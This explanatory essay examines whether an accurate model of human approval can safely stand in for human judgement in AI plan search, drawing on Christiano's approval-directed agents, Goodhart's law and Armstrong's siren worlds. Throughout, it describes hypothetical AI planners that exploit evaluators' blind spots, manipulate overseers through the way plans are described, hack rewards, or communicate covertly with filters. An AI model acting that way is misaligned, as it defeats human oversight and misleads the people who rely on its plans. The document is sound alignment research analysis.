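# Can an accurate model of human approval replace human approval when an AI searches for plans?

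## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that makes plans needs a way to tell good plans from bad ones. In chess, a programmer can write this test directly because the rules define checkmate. Nobody has written a reliable test for most things people want, so developers collect human judgements and train a second system to predict them. Each prediction takes little compute, and the planning system can request predictions as often as its hardware allows. AI safety researchers disagree about whether these predictions can fully replace human judgement, and much of the disagreement remains even if the predictions are assumed to be accurate.

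### A transit network for a new city

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) describes an imagined case in which operators have built an artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. They want it to design the mass transit network of a new city. They are not certain that it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, first on data about an invented city and then on stranger invented cities. The designs look sensible and come with arguments, metrics and other supporting evidence. Should the operators now run the system on the real city and build what it proposes?

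A *plan* here is a description of actions that a system could carry out, such as one of these network designs. The *planner* is the part of the system that generates plans or searches through them. The *evaluator* is the person, board or program that scores plans before construction starts. A *human model* is a program that predicts how a given person or board would judge a plan, and its score is *modelled approval*. Kumar and Garrabrant also use "human model" for imitations of human thinking, but their leading example is a highly accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval.

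*AGORA* (Cho and Wu, 2026) shows where transit planning needs human judgement, even though planners already have good optimisation software. The software picks a fixed number of routes that together reach every stop and connect with one another. Four measures of a design conflict: the cost to passengers, the cost to the operator, the share of trips that need no transfer, and the share of demand that goes unserved. This leaves many designs in which no measure can improve unless another gets worse, and choosing among them is a value judgement that the software cannot make.

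### Four ways to bring in human judgement

The city could build the network, run it for a year and ask residents to rate it. Their ratings would be based on experience of the actual buses. But the city would already have built any mistakes into the network before residents rated it. Developers who select a planner for its later ratings would also reward it for anything that raises them, and a publicity campaign might do that for less money than extra buses.

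Or a board could rate each plan before anyone carries it out. If a plan relies on a misleading publicity campaign, the board would rate it before the campaign had reached any of its members. But rating every plan this way would take a lot of work. Cho and Wu describe the virtual hearings that the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority held on a single draft redesign of its bus network. Elected officials spoke first, then residents had a few minutes each, and most of those residents argued for keeping their own route.

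A human model can take the board's place inside the search. The planner proposes a design, the model scores it, and the planner revises it, over and over, without anyone reading the intermediate designs. Cho and Wu built a small version of this. They drew meetings of eight simulated residents from a pool of 64 and had a language model write each resident's criticisms and votes. A planning program revised the routes in response, over at most eight rounds. A design passed if its average vote reached 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 and it met limits on unserved demand and on disparities between groups. Cho and Wu offer the system as a way to test how much results depend on who attends a meeting, not as a replica of real meetings, and they leave comparison with records of real participation to future work. *Search strength* is how hard a process selects plans for their score. It is low in this system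 because the program revises routes in response to criticisms for a few rounds, rather than searching through millions of designs for the highest vote.

The last arrangement is *sampling then checking*. The board accepts or rejects each of, for example, ten designs from a source that nobody has tuned to win the board's approval. The source might be a solver that handles only travel times and costs, or a model that imitates transport engineers. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a person's check is more informative when the planner has no model of the checker, though they concede that a transit system is for people and that a planner can hardly design one without modelling them.

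### Why anyone wants the model inside the search

The main reason to use a model is that a search produces more candidates than people have time to judge. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study a simple search called best-of-N, which draws N candidate answers, scores each with a reward model (typically a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), and returns the one with the highest score. In one experiment, reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, or 128,000 answers per model. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need over 2,100 hours, about a year of full-time work. Assessing a transit network would take longer than a minute, and a serious search would consider far more than 256 networks.

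Kumar and Garrabrant are wary of human models, but they give another reason to use them. When people write down an objective explicitly, they usually leave out things they care about. For example, a planner told only to minimise travel time could route night buses past the hospice windows. A board would object to that route, and a good model of the board would predict the objection even if nobody had thought to list it.

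In a discussion under *Human AI complementarity a goal for amplified oversight*, by Bridgers, Jain, Greig and Shah, a commenter addressed there as Charlie wrote that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems can predict the committee too. If the prediction is accurate, he concluded, the actual meeting is unnecessary. Bridgers, replying on the paper's behalf, asked how anyone would know that it was accurate. Finding out takes human input, and since values change and systems drift, she expected some human checking to continue even after a good result. She did not dispute that an accurate prediction would make the meeting unnecessary, but she denied that people can confirm the accuracy once and then stop checking.

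### Model error and human error

Two different things can go wrong when a model's approval picks the plan. Put everything on one scale, which is a simplification, and write U for how well a plan serves what people actually want, A for the approval the board would give it, and M for the approval the model predicts. Then

M − U = (M − A) + (A − U).

The difference M − A is *model error*, and A − U is *human error*.

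Suppose that in the board's past decisions, the good designs happened to come with long reports. A model trained on those decisions may give a high score to a padded report that the board would reject, which is model error. Now suppose a timetable gives riders two minutes to change buses, which is too little whenever traffic is heavy. The board approves it because the average journey times look good. A model that predicts this approval is accurate, but riders still miss their connections. A perfect model makes M − A zero for every plan but leaves A − U unchanged.

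It can be hard to tell which error has occurred. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) had language models vote on behalf of communities in Chicago and Houston. The models chose among 27 transit policies, covering every combination of three fare levels, three sales-tax levels and three driver-fee levels. The simulated voters were more averse to taxes than the benchmark, which was a travel-demand model that calculates which policy serves travellers best, not a count of real votes. Real residents might dislike the taxes just as much, but only real votes could show this. If they do, the language models predicted them well, and the gap is between how residents would vote and what the travel model calculates to be best for them.

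Requiring the model to be accurate also doesn't settle whose approval it should predict. Cho and Wu cite evidence that people who take part in public planning are disproportionately older, richer and car-owning. An exact model of the people who attend hearings would reproduce that skew.

The size of a model's error also depends on which outputs are checked. Developers usually test a model on ordinary cases and report an average, while a search returns the case with the highest score. Gui and colleagues note that with 64 candidates, about half of best-of-N's selections come from the top one per cent of scores, so a fault confined to that one per cent can determine what the system does while barely affecting the average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the mismatch between a reward model's accuracy on its training cases and its accuracy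 on the outputs that optimisation produces. The gap can open even when a score is informative overall. In a toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the score tracks quality across ordinary outputs but ranks a rare "hack" highest. However, such failures were rare in the real candidate pools that Gui and colleagues examined, and all of them occurred in code generation.

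### Approval, actual preferences and Goodhart's law

To define the U in the equation, Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish *actual preferences* from *approval*. Actual preferences are what people want upon reflection. They group approval with the procedures people use to evaluate their preferences, and describe it as what looks good to someone with limited information and limited time to think. Approval is therefore a proxy for actual preferences, and a human model is a model of that proxy. Kumar and Garrabrant call the distinction rough and allow that people may not have full access to their own actual preferences.

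Bridgers and her co-authors draw a similar distinction. They write that people under time pressure can misjudge what their own values imply, but that an action nobody would endorse even under the best conditions is by definition out of line with human values. Charlie doubted that "the best conditions" would determine a single answer, because people's conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone frames the arguments. The doubt is fair, and it matters more in some cases than in others. For a transit network, someone with a stopwatch at the bus stop can measure a good part of what riders want without asking anyone's opinion. For a school curriculum or a constitution, the only evidence about actual preferences is further, more careful human judgement.

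Goodhart's law applies wherever approval and actual preferences differ. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The popular version, which opens *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Kumar and Garrabrant explain it with school tests. If a student studies the material before taking the test, the score is a fairly good measure of what the student knows. If the student studies past tests instead, the score measures the ability to pass tests, and as it rises it may become a worse measure of knowledge. In this analogy, actual preferences are the material and a human model is the past tests.

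Several mechanisms go under the one name. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that has four of them:

- Regressional: the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the top scorer owes part of its score to luck and disappoints. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. A Bayesian estimate, which discounts high scores in advance, removes the predictable disappointment.
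- Extremal: the relation between measure and goal changes at extreme values. A board may judge ordinary networks well and have no useful instincts about one with four hundred routes.
- Causal: the measure accompanies the goal without producing it. If good designs tend to arrive with handsome maps, commissioning a handsome map does nothing for the buses.
- Adversarial: somebody games the measure, as a contractor might who has seen the board's checklist.

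None of this determines how large the damage will be. *On Goodhart's law* treats the measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy, and finds only a weak effect when the discrepancy follows a normal distribution. When very large discrepancies are common enough, a higher measure goes with a lower value of the goal among the top scores.

### If the model is exact

Assume now that the human model has no error, so it gives every plan the planner could describe, however strange, the score the board would give. The search then selects the same plan the board would choose if it had unlimited patience and read every one. Replacing the board with the model therefore adds no danger. Any remaining danger comes from carrying out the favourite among an enormous number of plans, and it would exist even if people did all the rating themselves.

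Even when the model predicts the board's approval exactly, the search can still go wrong because the board makes mistakes. A search for the highest approval favours plans that the board overrates as well as plans that deserve their rating. An exact model could also predict either a board with ten minutes per design or one with a week and its own engineers, and those two boards will overrate different plans.

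Approval-directed agents take the action their overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. Their defenders expect a careful overseer's judgement to be good enough, since a plan to deceive the overseer would first need that overseer's approval. Critics of grader-optimisation, their term for building a system that mainly aims for a high score from an evaluator, expect a strong search to find whatever the evaluator overlooks. Kumar and Garrabrant would like more work on planners that don't use human models, so that a person's approval remains independent evidence of quality. Bridgers and her co-authors work on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge systems more capable than themselves. Gui and colleagues treat the question as a measurement problem. They compare a model's highest scores with true quality and limit the number of candidates where quality starts to fall.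 Their method needs an independent record of which answers were right, and for a transit network most of that record is available only after the buses are running.

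## The case for letting a model's approval decide

Anyone who wants modelled approval to pick the plan has to explain why a search guided by a fallible person's opinion would stay harmless. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered an explanation in a December 2014 essay, which Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, hosts as *Approval directed agents*. He meant the approach as an alternative to the usual picture of an advanced AI, in which the system has a goal and does whatever achieves it.

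### Arthur, Hugh and the hypothetical rating

Christiano calls the AI Arthur and its human overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead look for the action with the best outcome, whatever Hugh thought of it.

Hugh rarely has to rate anything in person. In Christiano's simplest version, Arthur contains a question-answering system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. For each action, Arthur uses this system to predict how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This is a search over modelled approval, with Hugh in the role the transit board had earlier.

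Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can take more care over it than he could in reality. He can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, and he can rate choices much smaller than the final one. Suppose Arthur plays chess and Hugh is a weak player. Hugh might misjudge the final move, but he could still think hard about which lines Arthur should examine next, and billions of such choices might produce better chess than Hugh could play himself. Christiano also lets the hypothetical Hugh use computers, assistants and hindsight, which raises the separate problem of how strong an evaluator people can build.

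Each decision is limited by Hugh's judgment or by Arthur's ability to predict it, whichever is weaker. An agent that wanted to win at chess would play a strong move whether or not Hugh could see the point of it. Arthur plays the move only if Hugh would rate it highly after thinking it over and Arthur can predict that. A transit planner built this way would pass over a brilliant network if the board could not recognise its merits, or if the planner's model of the board were too crude to predict that the board would love it.

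Christiano considers the rule's limiting case, in which Arthur is so much smarter than Hugh that it knows exactly what he will say. Arthur then just does what Hugh instructs, and its decisions are only as good as Hugh's. So on Christiano's account, an exact human model provides the judgement of a well-rested Hugh with plenty of time, at very low cost per decision, but nothing beyond that. Christiano regards the lost brilliance as a serious drawback, but one that developers can see and work on.

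Even with a perfect prediction of Hugh's ratings, the choice of action depends on how Hugh assigns them. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else. Then driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh could prevent this by giving high ratings only to crossings that Arthur knew were safe. He could also make the ratings reflect the stakes, for example by giving 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.995 to waiting in either case. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has 0.995, so Arthur waits.

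### Why mistakes might stay small

Christiano expects approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". In his example, Hugh is so apathetic that he barely glances at what Arthur proposes. A system whose goal was a flawed version of Hugh's values would pursue that version hard, and it would have a reason to hide the flaw, since Hugh would correct it if he found out. Arthur has no reason to hide anything and does whatever a bored Hugh would approve, so its work is sloppy and somebody soon notices. The result is also mild if Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, because some of its cleverness goes unused.

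A rough model of a human might be enough to rule out the worst actions. Arbital's *Act based agents*, another of Christiano's essays, points out that a model needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that a user would not approve of being killed. Model error alone would lead to that action only if the model got a very easy prediction wrong. Similarly, even a model that misjudges the transit board's views on express buses would almost certainly predict that the board would not approve of demolishing the hospital.

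These arguments are persuasive about actions that are obviously bad. But Christiano's example of a bored Hugh is more troubling for the design than he suggests. If Arthur compares five bus networks, the one that looks best at a glance is probably an ordinary network. If it compares ten million, the winner may look good for reasons that have little to do with running buses. Christiano calls the result "lackadaisical", which fits the small search much better than the large one. Alex Turner, who coined the term grader-optimisation, attacks the design for this weakness.

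Christiano describes a case in which the system would not fail gracefully. If the developers accidentally specified some other intelligent overseer in place of Hugh, that overseer would have a reason to approve only of actions that look fine to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would find the mistake and the overseer would lose its influence. Christiano thinks a botched attempt to specify Hugh would usually produce something inert instead, but he is less confident when Arthur has to learn what "Hugh's approval" means from past ratings. An outsider could enter false ratings, or the simplest explanation of the data could be a program that mimics Hugh in order to steer Arthur. Christiano called learning from ratings promising but said in the Arbital essay that he would not want to use it where the stakes were high. Reward models are closer to this version than to the one with the question-answering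 system.

### What Hugh has to know

Christiano argues in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that Hugh can guide an advanced system even if he can't foresee the consequences of its actions. To judge one action well enough to guide the system, a person needs "everything that AI system knows — and nothing more". Judging a whole future that might last billions of years would require learning more than humanity yet knows and settling what kind of society is worth having.

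He illustrates this with two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that the diamond is in A. An AI whose goal was to get the diamond would choose A. An approval-directed AI will also choose A, provided that Hugh has at least the same evidence, thinks for at least as long and concludes that A is the better bet. The diamond may be in B, and Hugh could have found that out by reflecting for long enough, but the AI could not have acted on it. So for choosing a box, predicting what Hugh will think works as well as predicting where the diamond is.

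If this is right, a real person can do the rating in hours or days, so it doesn't have to come from an idealised Hugh after very long reflection. Developers can then collect real ratings and train a model on them. Christiano thought this turned the proposal from speculation into something people could build at the time. Developers can also compare the model with the person it stands in for.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people can understand everything their AI systems "understand". A planner may have years of ridership records for every stop, while the board has a ten-page summary. The board can then sincerely approve the wrong plan, and an exact model of the board will approve it too. Christiano regards it as an open question whether people can use AI assistants to reach that level of understanding.

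When a plan comes from a strong search, Hugh also needs to know how it was found. A network that scored highest out of ten million deserves more suspicion than the same network chosen from a shortlist of ten, because of regressional Goodhart. The planner has this information, so by Christiano's own condition Hugh should hear about the ten million before he rates the plan. A model of that better-informed Hugh would then rate such plans lower, though only as far as Hugh himself knows how to correct for the search.

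### Approval of each step

Christiano concedes in the Arbital essay that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. He proposes also applying the approval rule to the internal decisions Arthur makes on the way to an action, such as which calculation to run or which option to examine next. For each decision, Arthur would take the step that Hugh would rate highest.

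The later essay on abstract approval-direction makes the difference more precise. Let V(a) be how good Hugh would consider action a after reflection. Arthur could make every internal decision to raise the V(a) of the final action. Or each internal decision i could have its own score, Vᵢ, for how good Hugh would consider that step, and Arthur would take the step with the highest Vᵢ. Christiano prefers separate scores wherever developers can implement them.

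The transit planner might consider two internal steps: trying shorter waits near the hospitals, or rewording the summary repeatedly until the predicted vote goes up. If it chooses steps to raise V(a), it may well choose the rewording, because that works. If it chooses steps by whether the board would approve of the steps themselves, it drops the rewording, since the board would not want its planner spending the night on that. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives a similar example, in which a system searches for zero-day exploits (software flaws that nobody has yet reported) that would let it register the maximum approval. A person who could see this search would disapprove of it, however highly its result scored.

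This makes Hugh's task easier. He only has to recognise that a process is looking for plans he overrates, and reject that process. He no longer has to recognise the particular plan he overrates, which by definition he can't do.

But a search can find such plans without looking for them. Consider the step "compare the next thousand networks by predicted approval and keep the best". No part of it is meant to deceive, and a board would probably allow it. Repeating it ten thousand times selects for whatever raises predicted approval, including the board's mistakes. If Hugh approves of this procedure, the original problem returns. If he disapproves because he understands what long searches do to scores, Arthur stops short of the highest score and must choose in some other way, which Christiano's proposal does not specify.

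Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts of this kind along with Christiano's answers. One objector grants that an approval-directed agent might avoid searching for the top score, since its overseer disapproves of that, but asks what mathematics the agent will use instead. The objector worries that without it, the design may revert to taking the top score, with the same problems. On a forum copy of the 2014 essay, a commenter complained that internal approval only moves Hugh's errors one level down. A respondent said that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the actions, but admitted that even with a dumb generator, a long enough search will find actions that Hugh misjudges.

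The size of each step also matters. Rice reports Christiano's answer that Arthur searches over single actions, so a sequence that ends with Hugh brainwashed would need Hugh's approval at every step. Rice adds that this seems to depend on what counts as one action, and that Christiano sometimes treats something as broad as "help me stay in control" as a single action. A plan for a whole transit network is a very large action. Small steps offer protection only if the board, or its model, judges the design at each stage and not just the finished network.

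Hugh also can't approve every movement of data inside a computer, because working out whether he would approve requires moving data, so below some level Arthur has to run on fixed rules and learned habits. Christiano thinks this is no worse than for a goal-directed agent, which doesn't consult its goal for its lowest-level operations either. But in the Arbital essay on concrete agents, he notes that common training methods adjust a system's insides by working backwards from the desired output. This rewards any internal habit that produces approved outputs, including the rewording habit. He also had no theory of how a system made of approval-directed parts would behave as a whole. In 2014 he thought the most important follow-up question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it.

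Researchers have since built methods on part of this idea. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner described one, called MONA, that gives AI systems an incentive to use only strategies that people can understand and oversee. It limits how far the agents plan ahead and trains them myopically, rewarding each step without regard to later rewards. Lindner agreed with his interviewer that the work mostly concerns bad behaviour that training rewards, as opposed to bad aims that a model has for other reasons. MONA's claim is narrower than Christiano's, because approval decides what training rewards, but there is no guarantee that Hugh would approve of every internal computation.

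### Judging by the person as they are now

Even if Hugh overlooks other kinds of trickery, a well-designed approval rule might exclude plans that change Hugh himself. When a system takes control of the signal that is supposed to measure its success, this is usually called *wireheading*. For example, an agent might plan to maximize the number coming out of a box that contains a scoring program. If the agent can open the box, its best plan may be to rewrite the program. Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), calls this the easy problem of wireheading because it has a neat solution. The agent uses the current scoring program to judge each plan before acting. A plan to rewrite the program then gets a low score, because rewriting it achieves nothing that the current program rewards.

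In the hard problem, a person replaces the box. An agent that plans to maximise the person's eventual approval has a reason to deceive, flatter or brainwash them. Demski presents approval-directed agents as the same approach again, with the human judging plans inside the planning loop. Hugh as he is now would give a plan to brainwash him a very low rating, however delighted the brainwashed Hugh would be.

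Suppose a planner can either leave the board alone or run a campaign that would change its members' minds. Today's board rates being left alone at 0.9 and the campaign at 0.1. After the campaign, it would rate being left alone at 0.2 and the campaign at 1.0. A planner that maximizes the rating that is eventually recorded compares 0.9 with 1.0 and runs the campaign, while one that uses today's ratings compares 0.9 with 0.1 and leaves the board alone.

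Which board a learned model predicts can depend on small details of the design. In the version where Arthur learns from examples, it predicts the rating Hugh will enter later, if he enters one. A commenter asked whether this Arthur would show Hugh an argument that hacked his mind. Christiano answered that Arthur would hold fixed its estimate of the chance that Hugh ends up hacked, and would compare the actions on that basis. If p is the chance that the board ends up won over, the expected ratings in the transit example are

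leave the board alone: 0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p

run the campaign: 0.1(1 − p) + 1.0p

and the campaign comes out ahead only when p is above one half. Since p depends on what the planner expects itself to do, though, a planner that expected to run the campaign would thereby have a reason to run it. Christiano accepted that such a belief could fulfil itself. He put more trust in two other protections, which were to keep actions too small to contain a whole takeover and to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. That definition ties the rating to the board as it is today.

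With this in place, many related failures get a low score. A plan that relied on bribing the board after the vote, replacing or threatening its members, or editing the human model would have to include that step, and today's board would object if it read about it. The designer doesn't have to list these tricks in advance and prohibit them one at a time, which is a large advantage.

The same rule does not prevent a plan from misleading today's board through its description. The plan might call the campaign a "public information programme", or open with excellent average journey times and leave the two-minute connections to an appendix. The board would then rate the plan highly, even though no one had tampered with its judgement. Christiano acknowledges a stronger form of the problem in the Arbital essay on abstract approval-direction. Approval-direction removes the incentive to manipulate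 people through the effects of carrying out an action. An incentive remains to manipulate them when they look at the proposed action, and optimisation could produce actions that distort judgement merely by being viewed. He notes that some AI safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

An exact model of a human is no defence here, because it reproduces all of the person's responses, including the response to a description that would brainwash them. A commenter on the 2014 essay imagined a computer running an atom-by-atom scan of Hugh, with a dial for registering approval. The computer shows the simulated Hugh a detailed description of everything Arthur could do, and Arthur does whatever the simulated Hugh likes most. The commenter expected the winner to be a sequence of actions that brainwashed the simulated Hugh. A reply pointed out that this happens only if the search covers whole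 sequences, and that the harm comes from the description, not from carrying out the sequence. The real Hugh is therefore unaffected, but the plan wins because of what its description does to a reader, so its score is not evidence that the plan is good.

"The person as they are now" therefore describes Hugh only until he starts reading. He can't rate a plan without reading some description of it, and the planner supplies that description.

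Demski left open how anyone could trust the learned model of the person's evaluation, and how a system that judges individual actions could compete with one that plans ahead.

### Pride as a working example

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI with brain-like learning might behave, took up both questions in March 2026. He has never believed in the algorithms that Christiano proposed for building approval-directed agents, but he thinks the idea might still work without them. He looked for evidence in human psychology.

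Byrnes describes a man named Alex who takes pride in being honest. He suggests that behind this pride is at least one person, whom he also calls Hugh, who prizes honesty and whom Alex greatly admires. Alex would love Hugh's approval. Suppose Alex thinks of a way to trick Hugh into believing he is honest. If the trick worked, the real Hugh would be impressed. But the Hugh in Alex's imagination is appalled as soon as the idea comes up, so the idea feels bad and Alex tends to drop it. Byrnes attributes this feeling to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, which he presents as a hypothesis about the brain. In his account, Alex evaluates his plans using the imagined Hugh's reaction, and this protects the real Hugh from manipulation.

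This adds to Demski's argument a case in which something like the mechanism seems to operate inside a capable, general intelligence. Many people turn down a deception they are sure they could get away with. Byrnes acknowledges that other motives can outweigh Alex's pride, and that the mechanism depends on Alex's beliefs about what Hugh values, which may be wrong.

The example also involves a very weak search. Alex considers a handful of ways to impress Hugh and rejects the dishonest ones. Byrnes estimates that a person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that AI systems doing useful work on a large scale would need billions or trillions of evaluations. Alex's experience doesn't show what would happen if he imagined Hugh's reaction to a trillion schemes and acted on the one Hugh liked most. Even at a few plans a second, people are quite good at finding a version of a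 dubious plan that their conscience will accept.

Byrnes leaves two problems open, both close to Demski's. First, the system needs a learned substitute for the human supervisor, partly because its plans are expressed in its own inscrutable model of the world, and the substitute may judge plans differently from the person. Second, the substitute is limited to what the person knows. Byrnes imagines an AI inventing advanced nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. The supervisor doesn't know what this means, so a faithful copy of the supervisor can't interpret it either. When the human rates results from outside the system, the system can at least try the experiment and show what happened. With the copy inside the system, the copy has to approve an idea it can't interpret before anyone tries it. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether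 the analogy leads to a way of solving these problems.

An exact model would solve the first of his problems but not the second. Christiano's rule about the weaker of the two applies here too, but it is less reassuring. Christiano expected Hugh's lack of understanding only to make Arthur less useful. That holds if Hugh gives low ratings to what he doesn't understand. If he is impressed by it, as people sometimes are, he will give some plans high scores they don't deserve.

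A commenter on Byrnes's post also objected that no feedback corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. Byrnes had said that the admired figure could even be Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom can tell the admirer that he has misunderstood. Byrnes replied that he was not offering a plan for aligning AI. He studies such cases to learn how a brain can produce this kind of motive, much as the Wright brothers learned from soaring birds without building a plane that looked like one. His reply describes his aims fairly but does not answer the objection.

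Christiano's designs are better protected here because they still allow the real Hugh to be consulted. In the 2014 essay, he recommends that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when it wrongly believes it knows. The design in the Arbital essay on concrete agents makes such checks routine. One learning system proposes an action, and 99 times in 100 the action goes ahead. The rest of the time, a second learning system decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator, with help from other AI systems, scores both the proposal and the challenge. The proposing system learns to pick actions that would score best if the operator reviewed them.

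Reviews like these can catch a model whose judgements have drifted from the operator's. They are much weaker against a plan that the operator also misjudges, because she will approve it again unless the challenger or her assistants can show her what is wrong with it. Christiano says the scheme rests partly on the hope that the proposing system cannot learn ineffective actions that withstand criticism. He had earlier relied on a slightly less intelligent filter to screen what the operator saw. He dropped it after realising that the systems being filtered might implicitly communicate with the filter, and added that this might be a bad omen.

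## The case that searching for approval finds plans that only look good

Christiano's review scheme rests partly on the hope that no ineffective action can withstand criticism. Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* had given a reason to doubt this in April 2014, eight months before Christiano described Arthur and Hugh. It argued that people judge a proposal by criteria much simpler than the proposal itself, so a thorough enough search will find proposals that satisfy the criteria but are bad.

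### Worlds that pass inspection

Armstrong imagines an evil superintelligent AI that can only describe a possible future world and the steps that would bring it about. People inspect the world, and if they approve, the steps are carried out and the world comes about exactly as described. The AI must do all of this honestly and can choose only which world to show.

An AI that searches for approval will choose what Armstrong calls a *siren world*, one that looks irresistible and hides something terrible. A crude siren world might contain coloured flashes that scramble the inspector's brain. A subtler one would look complicated and a little frightening at first, with a hint of something worth understanding. The inspector looks deeper, finds patterns, and comes to feel that she is learning what she has always valued. Further inspection settles each of her doubts, but the world contains suffering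 in parts too complex for her to inspect.

Armstrong uses the term *inspection criteria* for everything people use to inspect a world, including their values, where they choose to look, how they follow up a first impression, the statistics they ask for, and any clever scheme for finding out what is really happening. Together, these are still far simpler than a whole world. An AI that knows the criteria can satisfy them and fill the rest of the world with as much misery as possible. Perfect criteria would prevent this, but anyone who had them would already have solved the problem of telling an AI what they value.

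Suppose a world consists of 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts, and the inspectors have time to check 100 of them. Any set of answers they get is compatible with 2⁹⁰⁰ worlds, even if they choose each question based on the previous answers, because 900 facts still go unchecked. This count proves only that bad worlds with perfect answers are possible. Real facts are related, so if the buses run on time at 100 stops, they probably run on time at most of the others, although a designer could deliberately make exceptions.

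The evil AI is needed only to show that siren worlds are possible. If it could describe such a world, a search through all possible worlds will reach that world even if the people running the search mean well. Armstrong had in mind Christiano's earlier proposal of "indirect normativity", which involved something like this kind of search. The transit planner has the same problem. If the candidates include a network whose faults are hidden from the board, the search will score it as highly as the board would, even if nobody designed it to hide them.

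### Why outnumbering the bad worlds may not help

Armstrong concedes that siren worlds may be rare. A siren world has to contain both the bad things and the machinery that hides them, and it is probably easier for people to be happy than to be miserable and convincingly pretend otherwise. So worlds that look wonderful and are wonderful may be much more common than siren worlds. If that were the only consideration, someone who chose the best-looking world, or chose at random from the best-looking few, might well get a good one.

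He thinks a second kind of world removes this comfort. A *marketing world* is the world that does most to impress the inspector, by whatever means. It hides no deliberate evil, but it may be poor or terrible in every other respect. People in a good world spend their time living well and don't keep announcing their happiness in case somebody is looking in. An inspector who checks whether people seem happy would give a higher score to a world where they did.

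In a later comment on the post, Armstrong turns this into a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after a population of happy, independent people without pushing them around. The other has puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. An outside observer will rate both populations on a scale that both superintelligences know. The one with the puppets has the advantage because it can arrange every detail for the observer, while the other must let its people live their own lives.

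A search for the highest score can return a marketing world even if good worlds are far more common, because the result doesn't depend on how many candidates there are of each kind. Suppose the board would give a million sound transit networks a score of 0.95 and a single flashy, unsound one 0.97. A search that covers them all returns the flashy one. A board that drew at random from everything above 0.9 would almost certainly get a sound one. Armstrong's remedy, a deliberately limited search, relies on this difference.

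The weak point is the assumption that the most impressive world is not also a good one. A later reader of the post noticed that marketing worlds seem to depend on a trade-off between the wants people have specified and the ones they haven't. Suppose a city has 100 million to spend, and each million spent on bus service adds 1 point to the board's rating. Each of the first 20 million spent on showpiece stations adds 2 points, and each million after that adds half a point. The top-rated plan spends 20 million on stations and 80 million on buses. It scores 120, against 100 for a plan that spends everything on buses, and riders lose a fifth of their service, which is a real loss but hardly a disaster. If every million spent on stations added 2 points, the top-rated plan would have no buses.

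Armstrong is right that the winning plan will be optimised to impress, but how bad that plan is depends on how long impressing people takes less of the budget than improving the service. The outcome is worse than we would expect from the budget if ratings stop at 1 and a persuasive description can get any plan to 1, because the quality of the service then no longer affects the ranking.

Adding more checks doesn't change the structure of the problem. Armstrong considers a process in which a summary filters the worlds, an automated test examines the survivors more closely, and a person looks briefly at the result. The search then favours worlds that pass both filters and charm the person. Different checks will put different worlds at the top, but he thinks they will all be marketing worlds. He is too quick here, because each check can also make it harder for a plan to pass just by looking good.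 If the board sends someone to ride the buses, for example, a good description of them is no longer enough.

A commenter suggested that this was just overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its examples instead of the underlying pattern. Armstrong agreed that the two were close in everyday terms, but said that the search he had in mind fits the wrong target, people's approval instead of what is good. The difference matters for whether an accurate human model is safe, because more examples usually reduce overfitting, whereas more examples of what the board approves make a planner better at finding plans the board will approve, including those it approves by mistake. Armstrong added that it might even take less data to seduce people than to produce a world that was good for them.

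The same commenter had a more practical complaint, that nobody can search through possible universes, so nobody will meet a siren world this way. Armstrong replied that Christiano's write-up did have this problem, and that people might one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a choice, glance at the result, and approve or reject it. He acknowledged that the danger in the second case comes less from the search than from the AI that chooses what to show, as in the original story. The complaint therefore holds against the literal version, which searches everything. Any real search covers a tiny part of the possibilities, and how likely it is to contain a siren or marketing world depends on where the candidates come from.

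### A planner that aims at the grade

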